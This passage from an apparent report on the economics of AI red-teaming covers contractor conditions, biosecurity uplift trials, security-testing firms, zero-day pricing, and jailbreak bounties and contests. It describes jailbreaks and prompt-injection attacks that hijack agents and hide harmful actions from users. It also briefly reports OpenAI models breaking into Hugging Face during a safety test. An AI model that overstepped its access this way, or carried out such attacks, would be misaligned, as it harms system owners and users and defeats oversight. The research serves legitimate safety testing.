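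Social media companies first relied on their own engineers to judge what was harmful. They often underestimated abuse of women and minorities because few had experienced it. As the work grew, companies moved it to contractors, often overseas, who had less job security and fewer legal protections. Gillespie and colleagues see AI developers following the same course. In an early Anthropic project, for example, several hundred untrained crowdworkers tried to make a chatbot behave badly and judged whether its answers were harmful.

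Outsourcing adds testers but doesn't necessarily give them a say in what to test. The developer chooses the subjects and the scoring rules, and contractors may not know which company they are working for or what it will do with their findings. A tester who notices an unexpected kind of harm may have no category to report it under and no paid time to investigate it. OpenAI's outside testers discovered GPT-4o's unwanted voice imitation partly because they had some freedom to explore, and contractors working through a timed queue have much less.

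Volunteers could offer a wider range of views. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked leading chatbots in an event open to children and others with no programming experience. But such events take a lot of work to organise, and developers decide whether to give volunteers access and whether to fix the problems they find. Gillespie and colleagues also warn against asking people from marginalised groups to relive discrimination without pay for a company's benefit.

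The argument is strongest for subjects reasonable people disagree about. Mercor asks its testers to work on "grey-area" topics, including political content and misinformation, where judgments of harm depend partly on who is judging. The argument is weaker for instructions to make a nerve agent. Few people would dispute that these are dangerous. The difficult question is whether they would work, and a chemist can answer that better than a representative sample of the public.

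The essay also rejects the idea that automation will soon make the workers' conditions irrelevant. It argues that software can probably never fully replace human judgement on contested subjects. This may underestimate automation, since developers already use models to generate attacks and grade answers. Either way, as the essay also argues, people are doing this work now, and a company that expects to replace them soon has less reason to improve their conditions.

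### Psychological harm

Red-teamers have to produce the kind of disturbing material that content moderators only look at. They often do this by imagining what an abuser or terrorist would want and talking to the model in that person's voice. Gillespie and colleagues quote one tester who suggested "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work" as a motto for the trade.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor". They divide it into four activities and compare each with a profession that has experience of similar strain:

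- **Playing a malicious person:** Actors sometimes have nightmares about a character's experiences or confuse the character's thoughts with their own. To prevent this, they use "de-roling", exercises that separate them from the part, and talk about the performance with others afterwards.
- **Imagining the harm:** Therapists can become exhausted by a stream of similar suffering that they feel unable to stop. Varying their cases helps, and managers could vary red-teamers' projects in the same way.
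- **Recording what the model produced:** Conflict photographers treat disturbing images like radiation, limiting the dose and watching for changes in their own behaviour, emotions and health.
- **Repeating the process:** Content moderators try to keep some emotional distance at work without becoming numb to suffering elsewhere.

Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which red-teamers reported guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. Some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. One possible explanation is moral injury, the distress people feel after violating their own ethics.

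Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not fully protect red-teamers from stress. In one experiment, volunteers had to give electric shocks to a virtual woman when she answered questions incorrectly. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The effect was weaker, but still present, when they communicated with her only by text.

This evidence shows that some testers have been harmed, but not how many. Crowdworkers in Anthropic's early study generally felt positive about their tasks. The risk must depend heavily on the subject, since someone testing whether a model obeys hidden instructions in a spreadsheet will see far less disturbing material than someone pretending to be a child abuser.

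Contract work makes the harm harder to prevent. A contractor may have no health insurance through the job and no paid time to recover, and a project can end before anyone notices that a tester is unwell. Admitting distress may also seem risky when the same manager assigns next week's tasks. Gillespie and colleagues note that demanding targets and insecure jobs can keep people from using counselling even when companies offer it. They also criticise the assumption that an event was safe because nobody visited its on-call therapists.

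Studies of content moderators suggest that support from colleagues is one of the best protections, but confidentiality agreements can make people afraid to discuss their work. When Mercor moved the Instagram workers to the lower-paid project, it also removed their support and social channels and their ability to message one another. Pendse and colleagues think many agreements may cover the flaws testers find but not their feelings about the work. They propose discussion groups across companies and an organisation like the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA to negotiate paid recovery time and health insurance for people who move between short contracts.

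Actors can qualify for their union's health insurance by earning roughly $27,540 a year. A Mercor contractor who earned the average $467 every week would make about $24,300 a year, so a red-teamers' union would probably need a lower threshold or higher pay for that contractor to qualify.

### Disputes over pay and employment status

Whether contractors are legally employees affects their right to a minimum wage, overtime and breaks. Platforms emphasise that people choose their own hours. Outlier's terms don't guarantee work or require contractors to do any, and its general manager described the job to AlgorithmWatch as a "flexible, low-commitment option for earning additional income". Workers point to timers, compulsory meetings and managers who remove people for being slow, which look more like ordinary employment.

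Steve McKinney, a former Outlier contractor, sued Scale AI in California in December 2024. He alleged that the company promised him $25 an hour but paid only part of it, and that it misclassified its workers as independent contractors. When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier about similar accusations, the company replied but did not answer the specific questions. Scale AI later agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the McKinney case, according to the law firm King & Siegel's page *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. Because the parties settled, the case produced no ruling on whether such workers are employees.

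Surge AI, which supplies workers to companies including OpenAI and Meta, faces similar claims. A proposed class action filed in California in May 2025 alleges that Surge saved a great deal of money by denying workers employment protections, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025).

A lawsuit filed in a Texas federal court on 8 May 2026 alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). That same day, Mercor's engineers published their account of paying out $2 million a day. In June, the company asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is private and usually deals with one person's claim at a time, so if the judge agrees,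 the other contractors may never learn whether the law entitles them to more.

Mercor's contractors also filed at least four proposed class actions in April 2026 over an alleged breach of their personal data the month before, according to HR Dive. The company collects identity details, work histories and recorded interviews to assure developers that its experts are genuine. For someone who tests models on weapons or organised crime, a leak could reveal both their name and what they know.

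## Biosecurity testing and the small pool of people who can do it

Marketplaces such as Mercor can find plenty of people with biology degrees, but few of them could judge whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers and governments get much of this testing from a handful of specialist organisations, whose staff often appear in each other's studies.

### What the work requires

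A tester needs laboratory experience because written protocols leave out much of what makes an experiment work, such as what healthy cells look like or which step tends to fail. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and struggle to put into words.

Most experienced biologists have never needed to think about weapons. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic describes working with experts who had decades of experience. They began by defining threat models: which information is dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate the AI would have to be. A single alarming answer rarely matters much, because doing harm often takes many correct pieces of information. Testers have to know which of these pieces an attacker could already find elsewhere. They must also get to know the model. Anthropic expected specialists in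 biology and in language models to spend more than 100 hours working with it, partly because the biologists might have to learn how to jailbreak it.

The findings can be dangerous, so testers have to keep them secret. Anthropic published only general conclusions from its 2023 project because it considered the details too sensitive. This secrecy is a sacrifice for scientists whose careers depend on publishing. Governments also hold some of the relevant knowledge. Anthropic acknowledged in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that they know more than companies about the plans of people who might use biological weapons. Much of that information is classified, so testers who need it also need a security clearance.

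Finally, qualified people have to be willing to leave other work. Ben Mueller, executive director of SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, wrote in Seth Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that the biologists and engineers on its AI team had all "resisted the temptation to join a biotech or AI firm". He was praising his own staff, but the temptation is plausible because OpenAI advertises up to $320,000 plus equity for a biosafety red-teamer.

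### The size of the pool

There appears to be no published count of people who meet all these requirements, whether they work at nonprofits, developers, universities, national laboratories or consultancies such as Deloitte. The available evidence comes from individual organisations.

SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), which doesn't give the number of staff. The review lists grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and the developers' own Frontier Model Forum. SecureBio also licenses its tests to several developers, has a contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and takes part in another for the European Union's AI Office. Mueller says all the frontier developers and all the major government AI agencies work with the team. What he calls a large network of outside specialists helps write its tests.

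The acknowledgements of one large experiment give a rough idea of who else does this work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped beginners in a laboratory. The paper thanks four people at SecureBio, four at RAND, four at Johns Hopkins University and 15 at six AI developers for help with design and operations. Some of them work on policy or logistics, so the list is not a count of biologists.

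Three of the four SecureBio staff also co-wrote the paper on the largest comparable experiment done at a computer. One of them, Jasper Götting, is a virologist who helped create the field's best-known virology test and sat on the laboratory trial's three-member adjudication committee. In 2026 he took over SecureBio's AI group from Donoughe, who stayed on as an adviser. Donoughe moved to RAND to work on emergency preparedness, which strengthened RAND without adding anyone to the field.

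This overlap makes the main studies less independent of one another than their separate author lists suggest. If these researchers have misjudged which skills matter most to an attacker, the mistake could affect the tests, the trials and the advice developers receive. The overlap doesn't prove that nobody else is available, since people in a young field naturally work together.

Employers are still recruiting. Active Site invited applications from scientists and operations staff when it announced the results of its laboratory trial in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Anthropic has advertised for researchers to lead red-teaming in areas including biosecurity. These advertisements show demand, but not how long the jobs stayed empty or how many good candidates applied.

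The most direct claim of a shortage comes from one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, who works at METR. In a post on lessons from the trial, this author argues that the main barrier to running more such trials is a lack of talent, "especially excellent ops", rather than cost (METR, 2026). The post encourages readers to apply to Active Site, so its author had a reason to emphasise hiring. Still, the published costs support the argument and suggest that the field is short of both virologists and people who can recruit volunteers and run a laboratory on schedule.

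### From expert probing to controlled trials

For a 2023 project, Anthropic reported working for more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts, who learned to converse with the model, jailbreak it and assess its answers. They used a secure interface without the monitoring applied to the public product. The project also produced quantitative tests based on the experts' knowledge so that staff could repeat some of the work on later models.

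If those 150 hours are the experts' combined time, they amount to less than four weeks of full-time work for one person. Anthropic did not disclose fees. Even at $400 an hour, the top rate advertised for civil rights lawyers on AI training projects, the work would cost $60,000. The difficulty was finding suitable people and giving them safe access.

The experts found that models could produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level, though infrequently in most of the areas they studied. Anthropic thought models might pose a national-security risk within two or three years if nobody strengthened their safeguards. But the probing had no comparison group. Anthropic wanted to run more experiments at the end of the project than at the start, and one of the most important was to measure how much more the models helped than a search engine.

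Anthropic later ran those comparisons as controlled trials. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its newest model had helped novices somewhat, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Expert red-teamers who separately examined the model reached mixed conclusions.

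Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Participants using it scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. The company said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who had a basic scientific education, and it added stronger safeguards as a precaution. The warning had come a little under two years after the 2023 forecast.

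These trials changed the experts' work more than they reduced it. Experts who would once have questioned the model themselves now had to design the task, write the scoring guide and grade the plans. They might also have to interpret an unclear result at short notice. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing an investigation by *TIME*, reports that Anthropic's red team spent hours in a hotel room analyzing a worrying test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They still weren't sure that the model was safe, and the company delayed its release by 10 days.

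Anthropic had also run a laboratory experiment in 2024, with eight participants and basic protocols. Those who used the model had no measurable advantage over those who had only the internet, and both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took the strong performance as a sign that tacit knowledge might be a smaller obstacle than many people thought, but the experiment was too small and its tasks too simple to establish this. Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum.

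### A trial at the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much models helped biology novices with work done entirely on a computer. Most of the team worked at SecureBio or Scale AI, which owns Outlier.

They recruited two groups. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without them. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience worked on longer coding problems, typically one each, either with models or without. Everyone could search the internet. People using models could switch between several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

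The problems came from eight sets of tests, at least five of which SecureBio had developed. Most multiple-choice questions had a 90-minute limit, while the longest task allowed 13 hours, including two hours to read a scientific paper. Participants recorded their best answer and their confidence every 30 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of answering correctly. Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is still a large effect, but novices with models got most of these very hard questions wrong.

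Four of the test sets also had scores from human experts, and novices with models outscored the experts on three. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in virology experiments, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, the novices scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. The experts scored higher on molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%.

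But the experts could not use models and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. The comparison shows that a novice with a model and plenty of time can outscore a hurried specialist who has only the internet. It doesn't show who would do better if both had the same time and tools.

The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% without a human, nearly double the novices' result. So in most cases the novices either failed to get the models' best answers or overruled correct ones. On the 13-hour task, novices with models did no better than the internet-only group. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the key scientific paper, which was the most useful source.

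The "novices" were beginners in biology, but some had worked in model evaluation or prompt engineering, and the participants included experienced red-teamers. Most of those doing the written tasks were in-person staff. The results may therefore overstate what ordinary people would have achieved with the same models.

Scale and SecureBio paid coding participants $50 an hour and the others $28. If every session had run to its time limit, the total would have been about 420 hours of coding work and 816 hours of other work, costing at most about $44,000 in wages. That is roughly a tenth of METR's $400,000 estimate for creating the Virology Capabilities Test, just one of the sets of expert-written questions the novices answered. Such questions also have to stay private. A few participants found questions from two public test sets posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data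 on one of those sets early.

### A trial in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether the same kind of help would let beginners do the physical work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off.

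The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attempted five tasks, three of which together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the tasks did not combine into a usable procedure. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no protocols or technical guidance. They had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

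Models did not help participants complete all three core tasks. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), against five with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing human cells, for example, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet-only group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining this evidence after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

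So few people finished that the main comparison was weak. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models, but not against a moderate one. Those models are now several generations old.

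| | At the computer | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on one task | 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Measure | Correct answers | Completion of three core tasks |
| Internet only | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Internet and models | Just over 17% | 5.2% |
| Participants' pay | $28 or $50 an hour | Hourly pay and a completion bonus, amounts undisclosed |
| Cost | Undisclosed | $1.9 million |

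*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common measure for such studies, which divides the performance of people with a model by the performance of people without one. A value of 1 means the model made no difference. The computer trial scores roughly 3.4 and the laboratory trial 0.8.

Several differences between the trials could explain the gap. Laboratory participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong. The models' answers also often included incorrect genetic sequences and materials, which a beginner had little chance of noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to do something with your hands.

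### Why laboratory trials cost more and take longer

METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, so the trial cost about $84 per participant-hour in the laboratory. If Active Site had paid them $28 an hour, the lower of the two rates in the computer trial, wages would have been about $634,000, a third of the trial's cost.

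Much of the remaining work is specific to laboratory trials. Active Site needed a laboratory large enough for dozens of beginners, with equipment and supplies for unlimited attempts. Safety officers watched the participants, and an ethics board and a biosafety committee had to approve the plans. Two coordinators collected the samples and shuffled them so that the scientists measuring them couldn't tell which group they came from. An independent statistician handled the random assignment. Staff had to count living cells and check genetic sequences to assess the results, whereas multiple-choice answers in a computer trial can be marked instantly.

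Lab work is also slow because cells take days to grow, and a beginner who contaminates them has to start again. Giving the participants faster computers or more AI credits would not have shortened those steps.

The laboratory work lasted eight weeks, but METR says the whole project took the dedicated attention of four people for more than a year, including time to design and pilot the tasks, get approvals and recruit participants. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants received OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, but had little time to use them. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports that experts at a meeting that January also complained that testing was falling behind what models could do, and that the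 role of tacit knowledge made biological risks especially hard to measure.

A written test can cost as much as a laboratory trial or more. METR reports that LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. Developers can run such a test on each new model at little extra cost, but it loses much of its value once models beat the experts, which now often takes only months. A trial's costs are also mostly fixed, so testing several models in one trial is much cheaper than running a separate trial for each.

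METR therefore suggests running a laboratory trial about twice a year and using the results to check the faster tests that developers run before each release. At the first trial's price, that would cost $3.8 million a year, which large developers could easily afford between them. Staffing would be harder, because if each trial took four people more than a year and a new one began every six months, two or three teams would have to work at once. METR expects later trials to go faster now that a team has learned how to run one.

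It also acknowledges that this schedule only makes sense if a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release. If anyone can download the model's weights, a result six months later is too late.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to work out how scores on ordinary tests relate to the help people get from a model, then estimating that help for each new model from its scores. Researchers would run human trials only for spot checks and for models with a worrying estimate. This would save a great deal of expert time, but it needs more trials than anyone has run. The two results above also show how misleading such an estimate could be if it relied on written tests to predict laboratory work.

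### Whether models can replace the experts

On many written tests, models already outscore the experts who were supposed to judge them. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Within a year, Claude went from below the expert score on the same test to well above it. A member of SecureBio's AI team says in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that models have nearly reached the maximum score on many biology tests.

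SecureBio has responded by writing harder tests. Experts score under 15% on its World Class Biology questions, which often depend on unpublished insights. On ABC-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can carry out technical steps in biological work, PhD biologists averaged 24% and frontier models matched or beat them. In one check, a laboratory robot successfully followed an AI-written protocol.

Models can also do some of the work around a test. Zhang and colleagues used them to read participants' written responses and label behaviour such as confusion or attempts to check an answer, a task that would otherwise have taken people many hours.

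Donoughe argues that the usual way of writing tests will stop working once models surpass the best scientists, because no expert will be able to supply the correct answers. He also reports that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities and how much they agree on supposedly settled subjects. This makes the problem more immediate, because if specialists disagree about the right answer, when a model's answer differs from the official one, either may be wrong.

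He suggests asking models to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done yet, then doing the experiments. This removes the need for an expert who already knows the answer, but somebody still has to choose a revealing experiment and carry it out safely. It would shift some of the demand from people who write questions to people who run laboratories. The method also doesn't suit new theories or research ideas, whose value may not become clear for years.

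Experts can also misjudge what other people can do. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the laboratory trial's outcome from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 forecasters with strong records. The typical virologist expected 30% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. The forecasters expected 8% and 16%, much closer to the true figures of 6.6% and 5.2%. With only 17 virologists, the difference between the groups is uncertain, but most people in all three expected the models to help more than they did.

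This casts doubt on the scores biologists gave GPT-5 when OpenAI asked them to estimate how much the model would help a novice. Virologists may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner, and a language model trained on experts' writing could easily underestimate the difficulty too.

How much of an expert's skill can be written down is still in dispute. Donoughe thinks tacit knowledge matters less than many scientists believe. The laboratory trial gives his view some support. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to depend heavily on personal instruction. But the other two core tasks proved much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested. Fewer than one in five participants completed either task, with or without a model.

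People still have to decide which threats to test. A model can suggest threats, but a developer that lets its own model choose among them is relying on the system under examination. Someone also has to read the results, decide whether they are serious enough to delay a release, and make sure that publishing them won't help an attacker. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security reviewed these risks for Hong and colleagues before authorising publication. Even routine checking is difficult, and METR asks how anyone will get through hundreds of pages of conversation to find where a model gave bad advice.

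Demand for experts may grow, because the next trials need them as participants. METR wants researchers to start piloting studies of whether models help teams of specialists do things that no novice could attempt. Such teams are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new. Each participant in the 2025 novice trial had 156 hours in the laboratory, about as much time as Anthropic reported spending with all its experts in 2023. At $77 an hour, the middle of Mercor's range for red-teamers, wages for an expert trial of the same size would come to about $1.7 million, nearly the full cost of the novice trial. It would also take 153 biologists away from their own laboratories for half of each workday for eight weeks.

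## Security firms on contract and outsiders paid per finding

Computer security has far more potential testers than biosecurity, because companies were paying for security testing long before AI developers needed it. Developers hire some of these testers through contracts with security firms and pay others per finding, through bounties and prize contests.

### What the firms sell

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular, an Israeli company first known as Pattern Labs, in 2023. It tests how much a model could help an attacker and how well the model resists attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. Calcalist reports that Sequoia Capital invested $30 million in a first round and joined other investors in a second round of about $50 million a few weeks later. Irregular (2025) reported annual revenue in the "millions" and named OpenAI and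 Anthropic as partners.

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* adds that OpenAI's system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 cite Irregular's evaluations, and that Anthropic and the British government use its framework for judging risks. Sequoia is an investor and profits if Irregular looks good, but anyone can check the claim about the system cards. Irregular is tiny next to Mercor, which took in $614 million in half a year. If the two are typical, developers spend far more on people who write and grade training data than on specialist security tests.

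Gray Swan, based in Pittsburgh, tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. It is best known for public contests on its Arena platform. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that have no safeguards. Gray Swan invites the best public contestants to do this paid work.

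Booz Allen, a large American defence contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), its head of AI says that many evaluations don't measure how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary. These measurements matter most to organisations that use AI, and Curi names no frontier developer among the firm's clients. Curi also reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the developers. That could help Booz Allen win work, although any firm paid by developers would also have ties to them.

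EquiStamp does third-party model evaluations and builds custom tests. None of the four companies appears to publish what it charges to test a model, so the most useful public price is for something EquiStamp would have to buy.

### The price of a harder test

Models now score so well on public hacking tests that the results are not very informative. David Slater, co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that his company's AI agents had surpassed every public test within four weeks. Slater sells an alternative to those tests, but other companies have the same problem. Cisco, for example, built its own benchmark in July 2026 because it had no better way to measure its new security models.

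A client asked EquiStamp for a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would require buying zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. He said that one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

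A test set of 20 zero-days would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million. The top of that range is slightly more than the cost of the eight-week laboratory trial with 153 beginners. That price would cover only information about the flaws. EquiStamp would still have to build a safe copy of each affected system, confirm that each flaw worked and keep it secret. It would also have to pay for computing each time it tested a model.

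The set would also lose value quickly. A zero-day makes a good test because the model can't have read about it. Once the software's maker fixes the flaw, the fix and descriptions of the flaw usually become public, and later models may learn them in training or find them online. A leak before the fix has the same effect.

EquiStamp would have little control over when this happened. The seller might have other customers, and one could get caught using the flaw. Another researcher could discover it, which is becoming more likely as AI models get better at finding flaws. EquiStamp might also feel obliged to report it, since everyone who uses the software is at risk until the maker fixes it. If half the set became public within a year, replacing those ten flaws would cost another $500,000 to $1 million.

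Sharing the set of flaws would lower the cost per model. The flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million per model for two models, and $100,000 to $200,000 per model for ten. But wider use makes a leak more likely, because each developer that runs the test on its own computers could keep a record of the flaws.

Canal said one frontier developer dismissed his concern, suggesting that its model could search the open internet for new flaws by itself. That would save the purchase price, but the model would probe systems whose owners had not agreed to a test. A week earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. If the model found nothing, the result would also be hard to interpret, because nobody would know how many flaws there were to find.

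*ZeroDayBench* (Lau, Sloot and Raj, 2026) offers a cheaper substitute for buying zero-days. It transplants 22 critical flaws that were already public into different open-source programs. Buying 22 zero-days at Canal's prices would cost $1.1 million to $2.2 million. But a model may recognise a transplanted flaw because it has read about the original.

Bounties pay much less for flaws than the market Canal described. *BountyBench*, another test of AI hacking, uses 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. Even the largest bounty was well under Canal's minimum, probably because governments buy flaws to use them in secret, while companies pay bounties so they can fix them.

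### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

Both developers run separate programmes for flaws in their software and for failures of their models' safeguards. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it accepted only software flaws. It argued that problems with a model's behaviour were not individual bugs that it could fix directly, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

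OpenAI had rewarded 209 reports of software flaws by March 2025, according to *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (eWeek, 2025). That month it raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 (*Security on the path to AGI*), and in November 2026 it increased the rewards again. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that critical flaws in OpenAI's main products now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. Exceptional ones earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for a good report and for loyalty to the programme. OpenAI is also planning a security "sprint" with outside researchers, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

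OpenAI's public bounty for safety problems began in March 2026 and mainly covers AI agents, such as those that browse the web for a user. An attack that hijacks an agent through hidden text must work at least half the time to qualify (OpenAI, 2026). The program excludes jailbreaks. Its top reward is $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn.

OpenAI pays for jailbreaks through private biology bounties, mainly for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer every question on a fixed list of dangerous biology questions. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had ten questions and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, or $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several jailbreaks. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward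 to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic's public bounty also excludes jailbreaks and covers only its infrastructure and code. Its invite-only bounties cover universal jailbreaks. The first, in August 2024, offered up to $15,000. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a bounty of up to $25,000 for a system Anthropic had not yet released. By spring 2026 the maximum was $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic restricts these programmes to people with relevant experience, partly so that it can answer submissions quickly.

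Finding a universal jailbreak requires much less knowledge of biology than working on an uplift study. The developer's experts have already chosen the questions and decided which answers count as dangerous, so the contestant only has to get past the safeguards. The developer can therefore use scarce biologists once and then draw on a much larger supply of people who are good at jailbreaking models. However, the bounty can't reveal threats that the experts' questions don't cover.

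### Contests with thousands of findings

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger contest between 8 March and 6 April 2025. Contestants tried to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated situations, such as a shopping assistant dealing with a customer too young to buy a gun. The institute was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers also contributed money.

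*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which succeeded. The $171,800 prize pool came to about $2.77 per success. Gray Swan (2025) reported that only 161 people won anything, so more than nine in ten contestants earned nothing. The winners averaged $1,067. The ten highest-ranked contestants shared about $53,700, almost a third of the money, and the highest earner among them received $9,262, about what a Mercor red-teamer would earn in 120 hours.

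The price per success understates what the findings cost, because many successes were variations on one attack or the same attack used on another model. Gray Swan later filtered the results and sampled 4,700 high-quality attacks for a reusable test, or about $37 of prize money per attack. The prize pool also excludes the cost of building the 44 situations, running the models 1.8 million times and judging the results.

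*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up with a $40,000 pool. This time an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. The judges accepted 8,648 of those submissions, about one in eight, so the pool works out to $4.63 per accepted attack. A few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

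| Programme | Who can enter | Prize money | Participants | Accepted findings | Prize money per finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty, 2024 | Invited testers | Up to $15,000 each | 183 | No universal jailbreak | None to calculate |
| Anthropic public challenge, February 2025 | Public | $55,000 in total | 339 | 4 | $13,750 |
| Gray Swan and UK AISI, 2025 | Public | $171,800 in total | Almost 2,000 | Over 62,000 | About $2.77 |
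| Gray Swan follow-up | Public | $40,000 in total | 464 | 8,648 | $4.63 |
| OpenAI safety bounty, spring 2026 | Public | Up to $7,500 each | Not published | 6 | Recent average $250 |
| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | Accepted applicants | $50,000 each | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

These prices depend mostly on what each programme counts as a finding. Anthropic paid thousands of times more per success than Gray Swan because its contestants had to clear eight levels of a challenge, while Gray Swan counted each rule a model broke as a success.

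NIST, the American standards agency, calls such contests a "unique way" to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. They are especially useful for comparing models, because the same crowd attacks all of them. In the follow-up, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model and 8.5% against the least resistant. But developers still influence what the public learns. Seven of the 22 models in the 2025 contest stayed anonymous at their developers' request, while the developers that sponsored it received records of all the attacks.

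### Who pays for unsuccessful searches

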